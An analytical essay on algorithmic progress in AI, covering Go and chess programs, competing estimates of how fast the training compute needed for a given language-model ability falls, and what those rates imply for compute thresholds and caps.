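From 2006, the leading Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which judged a position by playing out many partly random games from it. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks and beat one of the world's best players. Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, learned by playing against themselves, without human games. The network proposed moves and estimated who was winning, and a tree search improved on the proposals. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, and the improved network played the next games.

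Extra compute alone would probably not have made the older programs competitive. A commenter on Christiano's post says that KataGo, a later open-source program, plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core without searching ahead, and that the older programs can't reach this level even on large clusters. He attributes the improvement to hardware that made neural networks practical, since the search methods were already old. If this is right, counting only the compute used during play makes the learned program look much more efficient than it is, because it leaves out training, which uses the most compute.

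This compute requirement was high at first but fell quickly. AlphaZero's main Go run used 5,000 of Google's TPU AI chips for several days, or about 41 TPU-years. Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero needed eight times less compute to match AlphaGo Zero's strength about a year later. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of the method, used 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed ELF after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports this as a fiftyfold reduction. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a reduction of several orders of magnitude, which is more than Wu claims.

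The saving came from several modest improvements. KataGo searches deeply on only a quarter of its turns and plays the others quickly, so it finishes more games with the same compute and has more results to learn from. It also learns to predict who will own each point on the board at the end, which reveals the parts of the board it misjudged in a lost game. Wu measured the contributions by removing one technique at a time in runs of about two days. Each removal increased the training needed to reach a given strength by a factor of 1.25 to 1.65.

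The product of these factors is only about 9. Some of the remaining factor of five or six may reflect differences in engineering, since Wu's measure of compute was admittedly crude. Wu also suspects that the short tests understate the total, because several techniques helped more as the runs went on. If so, part of the gain depends on scale. The gain may also depend on the game, since *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions that techniques that save compute in Go may not suit chess.

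KataGo is the best evidence here that finding better algorithms can take little compute, since Wu worked with fewer than 30 GPUs. But Wu describes ten of the two-day comparison runs. If they used as many GPUs as the main run, together they took about as much compute as it did, and earlier failed attempts would add to that. DeepMind had also already used far more compute to show that Wu's starting method worked. KataGo's developers later used the compute they had saved to make it stronger, as Amodei says commercial developers do. By 2022, training its newest networks had taken over 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times the original run and more than half of what ELF had used.

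### How sudden the changes were

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looks for sudden jumps in the best program's rating, using the ratings that the Swedish Chess Computer Association has published since 1984. No jump up to 2018 was worth more than ten years of progress at the usual rate. The largest, in 2008, was worth four years. A much stronger program, Rybka 3, entered the list that year, but the association also switched to faster computers, so software explains only part of the jump.

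A smooth line of ratings can hide uneven progress in software, because the list records the combined effect of programs and the machines they ran on. It also leaves out Deep Blue, which had its own chips. Still, it shows that no single idea suddenly gave the computers people already owned ten years' worth of improvement at chess. A 2013 survey by Katja Grace, which Hernandez and Brown quote, also found that gains from algorithms mostly came in small steps in areas including chess, Go and several kinds of mathematical problem. Those gains were roughly 50 to 100% as large as the gains from hardware.

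Grace's survey came before AlphaGo, however, and it covered problems on which programs had been improving for decades. In a crossover, by contrast, a new type of method replaces the old one. Hernandez and Brown think efficiency may often improve fastest before an ability appears, when nobody can measure the improvement. The smooth record in chess is therefore weak evidence about fields where learned methods have yet to take over.

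### The cost of finding a method and the cost of using it

The table compares the cases. The chess row shows compute used during play, and the other rows show training.

| Field and date | Newer method | Older method | Decisive invention | Cost of finding it | Cost of using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, mid-1990s to 2021 | Stockfish 13, 20,000 positions a move | Rebel 6, 16 million positions a move | Riskier pruning, better scoring of positions | Thousands of test games for a single change, total unknown | Champion's level on a 1990s desktop (Stockfish 8) |
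| Digits, 1989 to 2022 | 80 passes through the data | 23 passes | Shifted images, dropout | Unknown | Twelve days on the 1989 workstation |
| Photographs, 2012 | AlexNet, about 3 × 10^17 operations | Hand-engineered systems, no estimate | Large network trained on GPUs | Unknown | Two consumer GPUs |
| Photographs, 2012 to 2019 | EfficientNet, 1/44 of AlexNet's compute | AlexNet | Several, including normalisation and automated design | Many trial designs, not counted | 1/44 of AlexNet's training |
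| Go, 2017 | AlphaZero, 41 TPU-years | Tree search, little or no training | Network trained through self-play | Unknown | 41 TPU-years |
| Go, 2019 | KataGo, 1.4 GPU-years | ELF OpenGo, 74 GPU-years | Better use of self-play games | At least ten two-day runs, after AlphaZero | 1.4 GPU-years |

The idea that better methods won through cheap inventions holds up better for the cost of using the methods than for the cost of finding them. Apart from AlphaZero, every winning method in the table ran on hardware that a small group could afford at the time or soon afterwards. The column on finding is mostly blank, and its few entries suggest a lot of experimentation. Nobody recorded the failed attempts, and a rerun can't recover them, because whoever runs it already knows which method won.

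Experts in 1990 disagreed about how far deeper search would take chess programs. Hans Berliner and colleagues, who had built one of the strongest chess machines, concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The team that went on to build Deep Blue predicted that deeper search would take its machine to a rating of 3400. Regan judges that the outcome fell between the two forecasts. A developer choosing between deeper search and more chess knowledge that year could not have known which would work better, and would have needed enough compute to try both.

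People also choose which fields to study in hindsight. Another commenter on Christiano's post objected that chess has a long, well-measured record because progress there was slow and steady, and that in other problems a single paper has cut the compute needed by many orders of magnitude. Hernandez and Brown chose tasks that had attracted heavy investment and where everyone agreed that progress had been large. Neither chess nor these tasks give a fair sample of inventions, and the two choices could bias the result in opposite directions.

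Reruns also favor the program written for the hardware they use. Tests on new hardware exaggerate how much better the newer ideas are, because nobody spent the past 25 years adapting Rebel to modern processors. On old hardware the bias is reversed, since nobody has fully adapted Stockfish to a 486. hippke guesses that doing so might cut the compute it needs by another factor of a few.

In Go and image recognition, the first demonstration used far more compute than a later version needed. KataGo appeared little more than a year after AlphaZero and needed a small fraction of its compute. A cap set between the amounts of compute used to train them would have blocked AlphaZero and allowed KataGo, but Wu might not have looked for a way to train such a program with less compute if DeepMind had not already shown that the method worked.

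## How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-4 the way hippke re-ran old chess engines, so researchers estimate a yearly rate for language models from the models that developers have released. They need each model's release date, estimated training compute and score. They can then draw a line through the models that reached a given level of ability with the least compute, or fit an equation that predicts ability from compute and date. Anson Ho reviewed the published results for Epoch AI in February 2026 and found that their error bars range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

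### Lines through the cheapest models

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how the calculation works. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and performs better. The compute needed to match the older model had therefore fallen at least 11-fold. If m is the number of months between the releases, the yearly factor is

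g = (C_old / C_new)^(12/m),

which here is 11^(12/7.5), or about 46. The newer model reasons at length before it answers, however. On one standard set of tests it produced about 60 million tokens, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, so users pay back part of what Alibaba saved in training.

An estimate based on a single pair of models can take almost any value. Grok 4 and GPT-5 differ fivefold in compute and were released a month apart, so the same formula gives a rate of 5^12, or roughly 240 million-fold a year. Ho doubts that this reflects real progress.

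A more careful attempt uses many models and several levels of ability. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher scored models from 2023 to 2025 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, he took the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. A weighted mean of the slopes, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gives about 60-fold.

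Much of the gap between the median of 16 and the weighted mean of 60 comes from the line for a score of 45, where the compute needed fell about 30,000-fold a year. The line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, but algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Even without Grok 3, the line falls more than 3,000-fold a year. Leaving out the whole line lowers the weighted mean to about 25-fold but hardly changes the median, so the median is the safer summary of Scher's data. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

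Errors in the compute estimates can badly distort the results, because the method always picks the lowest figure. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates of about 200-fold because two models had wrong compute figures. Many closed models are also missing from the data, because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used. GPT-4 is the first model in Scher's data to pass a score of 5, although GPT-3.5 Turbo had already passed it. If GPT-3.5 Turbo took less compute than GPT-4, as it probably did, the line for that score starts too high and falls too steeply. Models missing from the end of a line would make it fall too slowly.

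### Equations for compute and date

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is the usual source for the claim that compute requirements fall threefold a year. It covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023, and measures how well they predict text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The starting point is an equation for a model's prediction error,

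L = A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are constants to estimate. Ho and his co-authors multiplied N and D by factors that grow at a steady rate each year, as if every developer's model and data became larger with time. They then looked for the growth rates that best matched the scores. Because compute is about 6ND, the yearly gain in compute efficiency is the product of the two factors.

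*Algorithmic progress in language models* tries about 90 versions of the equation and tests each on models left out of the fit. In its preferred version, the required compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Ho's review, using updated data, gives a wider interval for the yearly factor, 1.5 to 64. The 8.4-month estimate covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later work that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason step by step.

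The same approach gives a similar rate for image recognition. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used about a hundred vision models and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it 2.5-fold a year. The interval for the doubling time is again wide, from 4 to 25 months.

Ho and a different group of co-authors tried a simpler equation in 2025. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

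C = k ln F + b.

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of a developer's methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models; within each family, the models share the same methods and data but differ in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given ability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

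Because the slope k is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest error in it greatly changes the estimated fall in compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a fall of about 4-fold with the slope from the Llama 2 family and 20-fold with the slope from Llama 3.1, where extra compute appeared to help less. The estimates rely on twelve Llama models in three families, and range from 1-fold to 50-fold across those families.

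Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out a more basic weakness in the 2024 equation, which assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If developers with better methods tend to use more or less compute than others, the estimate will be wrong.

The error can be large, as an example with two developers shows. Suppose the larger developer has ten times the compute of the smaller but methods only half as efficient, so its model is only as good as one the smaller could train with five times its own compute. A researcher who can't observe the difference in methods will underestimate how much compute helps and attribute too much of the progress to the passage of time. If both developers increase their compute fivefold a year and their methods improve threefold a year, the researcher will estimate that methods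 improve nearly tenfold a year. If the larger developer's methods are instead twice as efficient as the smaller's, the estimate is only 1.6-fold.

Whitfill's summary, *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, confirms that the error can make estimates too high or too low. Ho takes the objection seriously and writes that growth could be up to nine times slower than his 2024 paper estimated. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 1.1-fold.

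Ho still thinks progress is fast. His best guess, including post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He argues that different approaches are all consistent with rates of several-fold a year, and that simple comparisons between models agree. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a yearly gain of 2- to 5-fold. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho was the lead author of both the 2024 and 2025 papers and Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates.

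### Better data, distillation and test scores

At tenfold a year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Ho finds it hard to believe that changes in model design explain this, because the two models are not that different. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data. The 2024 equation can't separate better data from better algorithms, because either could help a model learn more from each token. Patel and Han also attributed most of the gain in their experiments, described earlier, to data, but they tested only small models.

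Holding the data fixed gives a much lower rate. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach used documented records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024. Contestants train a network about the size of the smallest GPT-2 model to a fixed prediction error, as fast as they can, on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They must all use the same data. Gundlach estimates that the compute needed to train such a model fell about 30-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 1.6-fold a year.

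Gundlach estimates that better data, and better use of it, would raise the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. Part of that increase comes from having more text. GPT-2's developers trained it on the same text many times, and he thinks a larger collection of similar quality would have made training much more efficient. He puts the gain from quality alone at two- to fourfold over the period.

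The contest's rate of progress may be too high to apply generally, because some record-setting tricks work only at one model size and the contest's founder expects that several won't carry over to larger models. But the rate may understate progress at commercial scale, because the contest excludes inventions that help only large models.

Distillation adds to the disagreement because researchers treat it differently. The main analysis in the *Rosetta Stone* paper excludes distilled models where they can be identified, because their compute counts are misleadingly low. Scher includes them because he wanted to know how soon others can match an existing ability, and in practice they can often learn from the models that already have it. That is reasonable for his purpose, but the rate at which required compute falls then depends on access to those models. If a leading developer stops others from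 using its model's outputs, they lose part of the compute savings even if their algorithms stay the same.

Test scores can also rise faster than ability. Developers tune new models to well-known benchmarks, and some test questions end up in the training data. Scher's index includes tasks in which a model uses software tools, and hardly anyone trained models to do that in 2023, so the index may underrate older models. Ho thinks tuning should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, because newer models also do better on tasks they weren't tuned for.

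The later estimates may be higher partly because progress really sped up. Ho reports that early reasoning models gave an efficiency gain of roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. A study that ends in 2023 or covers only pre-training can't include this gain. But reasoning models also use more compute on each answer, as the Qwen example shows, and a count of training compute leaves that out.

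### What the headline rates count

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that well-known estimates agree only by coincidence, because each describes something different. His examples are Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and an estimate by Gundlach and others that the cost of running a model of given quality falls threefold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware.

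He attributes most of Epoch AI's figure to scale. Suppose researchers invent the Transformer, never improve it, and simply train larger Transformers each year. If its advantage over the older LSTM design is ten times as large at the new scale, the 2024 equation will show another tenfold gain in algorithms, even though the algorithms haven't changed. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar argument: the compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year, so that growth may account for gains that earlier studies attributed to the passage of time. In *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of that work, they add that the measured rate depends on which older method serves as the reference.

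Cunningham and colleagues compare the usual method to how economists measure technical progress, as the growth left after accounting for labour and capital. They think this model is wrong for AI if better algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. In their extreme example, new algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute, so a developer with fixed compute would eventually gain nothing more from them, even though past data showed rapid progress. The scaling experiments in the next section give evidence of how strong this effect is in practice.

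Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes some gains twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys more, and the larger cluster is only 40% busy because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. Its engineers then get back to 60%. If the company counts this as a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it has counted the same improvement twice. Byrnes is speculating, because Amodei hasn't published a breakdown. But Amodei's essay includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware among the gains, and the fourfold figure is explicitly a guess. Byrnes attributes the falling cost of running models mainly to distillation, which lets small models do work that used to need large ones.

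Byrnes's own estimate for the core learning algorithm is much lower. Apart from the Transformer and the right settings for it, he thinks improvements have raised its efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, Karpathy's small language model, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips, and 8 from better data.

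Byrnes estimates that improvements in learning algorithms and data, the two factors that matter for a threshold in FLOP, reduced the operations needed 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. The total cost fell 2.5-fold a year. His breakdown is a guess that he did not check in detail, and he has no experience of training language models. Still, the 1.7-fold figure is close to Gundlach's range of 1.6 to 2.2, which also comes from models of GPT-2's size. Both results are weak evidence about models trained with a million times more compute.

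### Estimates since mid-2026

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four older estimates into the newest one, a rate of 2.5-fold a year with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He is mainly interested in the compute needed to run AI systems that do research, so he gives priority to the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. That cost fell about 3.2-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. The other three estimates concern training, but because the pooled figure gives priority to the one about running models, it is a poor guide to how quickly a threshold on training compute becomes outdated.

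Tadepalli also calculated how much the disagreement matters for whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more chips or staff. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

Other recent publications reuse earlier figures. *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, used rates of threefold and sixfold. *The Closing Window* took its range of 3 to 60 from sources including the 2024 study and Scher's post. Its lower end is therefore a pre-training estimate that stops in 2023, and its upper end is a weighted mean that depends heavily on one line. On Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, no title listed since Ho's review mentions a new yearly rate.

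| Source | Evidence | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Pre-training, including data | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Epoch AI, vision study | About 100 vision models | Image classification | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 8) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on 38 benchmarks, slope from 12 Llama models | Mostly pre-training, without known distilled models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
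| MIRI, Scher's analysis | Cheapest models at each score, 2023–2025 | Includes data, distillation and post-training | 16-fold (median), 60-fold (weighted mean) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's review | Judgement based on published work | All training compute | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| Gundlach | Speedrun records and GPT-2, 2019–2026 | Fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold (2.2 with better data) |
| Tadepalli | Four earlier estimates | Mainly compute for running models | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) |

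Official forecasts have used a rate well below Ho's best guess. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used a threefold gain a year and projected a total gain of about 27-fold over the three years to the end of 2026. A tenfold gain a year would give 1,000-fold over the same period.

### Catch-up and the frontier

Scher measures catch-up progress, which is progress towards abilities that some model already has. It is harder to measure progress at the frontier, which is how much algorithmic advances improve the most capable models for a given growth in compute. Measuring this directly would require training models with ten-year-old methods on today's budgets. Researchers instead train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

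The two rates can differ in either direction. Followers can distil the leader's model and know that the ability is achievable, which makes catching up faster. At the frontier, each further gain in ability may take much more compute than the last. Better methods would then contribute a larger share of the improvement in the best models, even if followers were catching up slowly.

If a threshold is meant to keep everyone from a known dangerous ability, its safety margin shrinks at the catch-up rate, because a developer training just below the threshold can use better data, distillation and post-training as well as new algorithms. Ho's and Scher's overall guesses are therefore more relevant here than Gundlach's 1.6, despite their wide error bars. With Ho's interval, a tenfold margin lasts between seven months and a little over three years. The margin should last longer than these guesses imply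 if no model has the dangerous ability yet, or if the first developer to build one keeps it from others, because other developers then have no such model to distil.

Scher also made a testable prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on his index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. He expected that a year later the least compute needed to train a model that scored 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold fall. A critic who considered his method unreliable predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a fall of about thirteenfold. The date has now passed, so anyone with comparable scores and a sound compute estimate can check both predictions. But the test would compare only one pair of models, and Scher's interval runs from a twofold to a two-hundredfold fall.

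## Experiments on whether better algorithms depend on large compute

The yearly rate at which compute requirements fall doesn't show who benefits. That depends on how much compute it takes to find an innovation and how much it takes to benefit from it, which writers on compute controls often don't separate. Re-runs of old programs showed very little about how much compute it takes to find an innovation, but for language models there is evidence on both.

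### What it cost to find the methods in two large models

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware. The total for the Transformer paper is about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. At full speed, that machine would need five or six days for the work, while eight H100s, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022, would need less than an hour and a half.

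Nine of the 36 innovations took hardly any operations to develop. Most of these are ways of spreading a large training run over many chips. They don't change the mathematical result, so the inventors only had to check that training ran faster. That check takes few operations but sometimes requires a lot of hardware. Tests of one such method, from 2021, used a cluster about as fast as 480 H100s.

Barnett then estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and also about half under a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

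That half is an average over ten years in which experiments grew much larger. By the figures in Barnett's appendix, 18 of the 36 innovations took less than 10^21 FLOP. That was true of seven of the ten from before 2020, eleven of the eighteen from 2020 to 2023, and none of the eight from 2024. The experiments for one of the 2024 entries, DeepSeek's version of the mixture-of-experts design, took 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. In this design, each token passes through only a few of the network's many specialised parts. The hardware count is even less informative about recent work, because 13 entries have no hardware figure, including all eight from 2024.

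Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the operations used per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval: 1.9 to 3.4). Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, the median experiment in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP on hardware equal to about a thousand H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level could slow progress. Such caps would be 10 to 100 times below the compute developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

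Growth in the compute used for experiments doesn't prove that researchers need more of it. Barnett's data show that researchers with bigger clusters run bigger experiments, and under a cap they would test at smaller sizes and stop unpromising runs sooner. However, his totals leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the earlier research on which each paper built. Nobody knows how much compute that adds, but it would have to be a lot to greatly reduce the number of innovations that fit under 10^21 FLOP. Multiplying the compute for every innovation by ten would lower that number from 18 to 14, and multiplying it by a hundred would lower it to 11, because many of them used very little compute.

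A more serious weakness is that Barnett gives every innovation the same weight, so a new way of cutting text into tokens counts as much as the Transformer. To judge how much progress a cap would have prevented, one also needs to know how much each innovation helped, and at what scale. He also covers only pre-training methods that developers of open models described in public, so anything OpenAI, Google or Anthropic kept to themselves is missing.

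### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues ran an ablation experiment on a Transformer language model with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and recorded how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error.

Most of the components saved little compute. The largest gain came from normalising values before each layer instead of after it, which cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. AdamW, now the standard method for adjusting parameters, cut it by a factor of 1.67 compared with an older, simpler method. Rotary encoding, a newer way of representing each token's position in the text, gave a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The choice of schedule for lowering the learning rate changed the compute needed by less than 5%.

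The gains from individual improvements also overlap. Multiplying them together, including the step from the LSTM to the Transformer, predicts that a modern Transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but the measured factor was 7.9. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components of the Transformer at once, multiplication predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but they measured a 1.33-fold loss. They compare this to a Model T engine, which would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so anyone who swaps one part at a time will overrate each part.

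The figures in *pretraining progress is mostly data* show a similar overlap, although Patel and Han describe the gains from data and from model design as mostly independent. They base this on test scores, which were roughly the sum of a data effect and a design effect. Measured in compute, their factors of 12.0 and 3.7 would multiply to 44, but their joint estimate of 1.57-fold a year comes to only 15 over six years. A company that finds many small multipliers, as Amodei says the leading ones do, may therefore gain much less than their product.

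A factor of 7.9 is far smaller than the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies. For improvements they could not test well, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from the literature of about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold for data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total of 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

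### The Transformer's advantage at larger scale

The missing factor might come from innovations that are worth more in larger runs. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips. For each design, they fitted the prediction error L to

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

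where C is training compute and 1.9 is the error that no amount of compute removes. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. For an early Transformer without the later refinements it was 0.089, so nearly all of the change in slope came with the Transformer itself. Replacing AdamW with the older procedure hardly changed the slope either.

Setting the two curves equal shows how fast the advantage grows. If a Transformer trained with compute C reaches some error, the LSTM needs more compute by a factor proportional to

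C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39.

The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute, slightly more than the doubling assumed in the earlier example, where a cap at 10^23 FLOP lasted for decades. But the cap would last that long only if the advantage of every year's inventions grew with compute as the Transformer's does.

Even the 29-fold advantage that Gundlach and colleagues report at their lower target error seems to lie slightly beyond their data. On the published fit, an LSTM needs several times 10^17 FLOP to reach that error, while the rule C ≈ 6ND puts their largest LSTM run at about 10^17. They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model, and estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer gives a 352-fold advantage at that scale. Nobody has trained an LSTM for comparison in the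 five orders of magnitude that this extrapolation covers.

Gundlach and colleagues cite some outside support for a difference in slope. In work on speech, Transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs, but in studies of other tasks, changing the design hardly affected the slope. They acknowledge that their LSTMs may be badly tuned. Researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers, and almost nobody did the same for LSTMs. A better training recipe for LSTMs could narrow the gap or change how it varies with scale.

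### A correction that pays only in large runs

The other scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training text, without changing the network's architecture. With a given amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into model size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training text as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, in work known as Chinchilla after their model, found that the two should grow at about the same rate.

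Kaplan's group worked with small models, left some of the parameters out of the count and used a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. At the sizes they tested, the mistake makes almost no difference to efficiency. Assuming the Chinchilla result is correct, Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the efficiency gain from the correction at any scale. The gain is a factor of 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, 1.2 at 10^20, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. These figures apply to a developer who had followed Kaplan's advice exactly, and it is unclear how many did.

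According to Barnett's catalogue, the Chinchilla experiments used about 10^23 FLOP, roughly 2,600 times as much as all the experiments in the Transformer paper combined.

### How much of the total is extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gain from the Transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else. Together these multiply to 3,360, about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain. Because the gains multiply, they use logarithms to calculate each one's share, and the two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain. Most of the remaining factor of 2.6 comes from mixture-of-experts designs, for which they took a factor of 2 from the literature.

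The total is extremely sensitive to the slopes. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, and the curves keep their measured position at 10^16 FLOP, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The total also differs between versions of the paper, and the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930 for the same period.

The share of the two scale-dependent changes has been steadier. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the work, put it at 91% for a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a summary. But the share depends on what the total includes, and Gundlach and colleagues did not count gains from data. Adding the factor of 12 that Patel and Han measured for data lowers the share to about two-thirds, though data may matter less in large runs.

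Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls the extrapolation heroic and points out that the dependence on scale might change with scale. He still gives the result considerable weight because it would explain how a few design changes could produce such fast measured progress. But the result doesn't explain why capabilities kept improving over a year when training compute grew little, and he thinks better data explains that more easily.

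The experiments make a good case that the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute over the range tested, but they are a poor guide to the size of that advantage at the frontier. They also compare the Transformer with a design that no leading developer still uses. Gundlach and colleagues show why the choice of baseline matters, using a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. These models seem to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers with the same compute.

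### Tests on somewhat larger models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly at large scale. They tested five innovations on smaller versions of GPT-2. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and counted how many it needed to match the unmodified version.

The paper classes layer normalisation, rotary encoding and Flash Attention as independent of scale. Henry Josephson, one of its co-authors, writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that combining the three reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 in a model of about 165 million parameters. The revised paper attributes that figure to a model of about 50 million parameters, and reports a factor of only 1.8 for one of about 110 million. The gain was supposed to be independent of scale, but it roughly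 halved when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to show whether it keeps shrinking.

The innovations classed as dependent on scale were multi-query attention and sparse attention, which reduce the memory or computation a Transformer needs to relate each token to earlier ones. Both made training less efficient on the smaller model, with factors of 0.67 and 0.52, and were almost neutral on the larger one, at 0.93 and 0.96. This trend fits the theory that their benefits grow with scale, but neither improved training efficiency at the sizes tested. Sanderson and colleagues count multi-query attention as scale-dependent largely because it makes finished models more efficient to run, rather than to train.

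Josephson compares the 3.5 with a factor of 10 to 50 for the Transformer "at large scale", which his team did not measure. The paper's estimate of 20 to 50 comes from the translation tests in the original Transformer paper. In those tests, the smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, while the best comparable older system took 7.7 × 10^19, 23 times as much. A larger Transformer took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to perform about as well as a group of older models that had taken 1.2 × 10^21, 52 times as much.

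These runs were modest even for 2017, which weakens Josephson's argument from them. The Transformer beat its rivals by a wide margin in the experiments that introduced it, and in Gundlach's tests it was already ahead at about 10^15 FLOP. Its advantage probably grew later, but its inventors could see that it was useful before anyone scaled it up.

Gundlach found that refinements since the Transformer have been worth less than a factor of ten at small scale. Patel and Han's results partially test this at larger scale, because they compared only Transformers, from GPT-2 to a 2025 recipe called OLMo-2. Their factor of 3.7 for six years of model design agrees with Gundlach's finding, but it doesn't rule out larger gains at the frontier, where Patel and Han suspect that some of OLMo-2's changes matter more.

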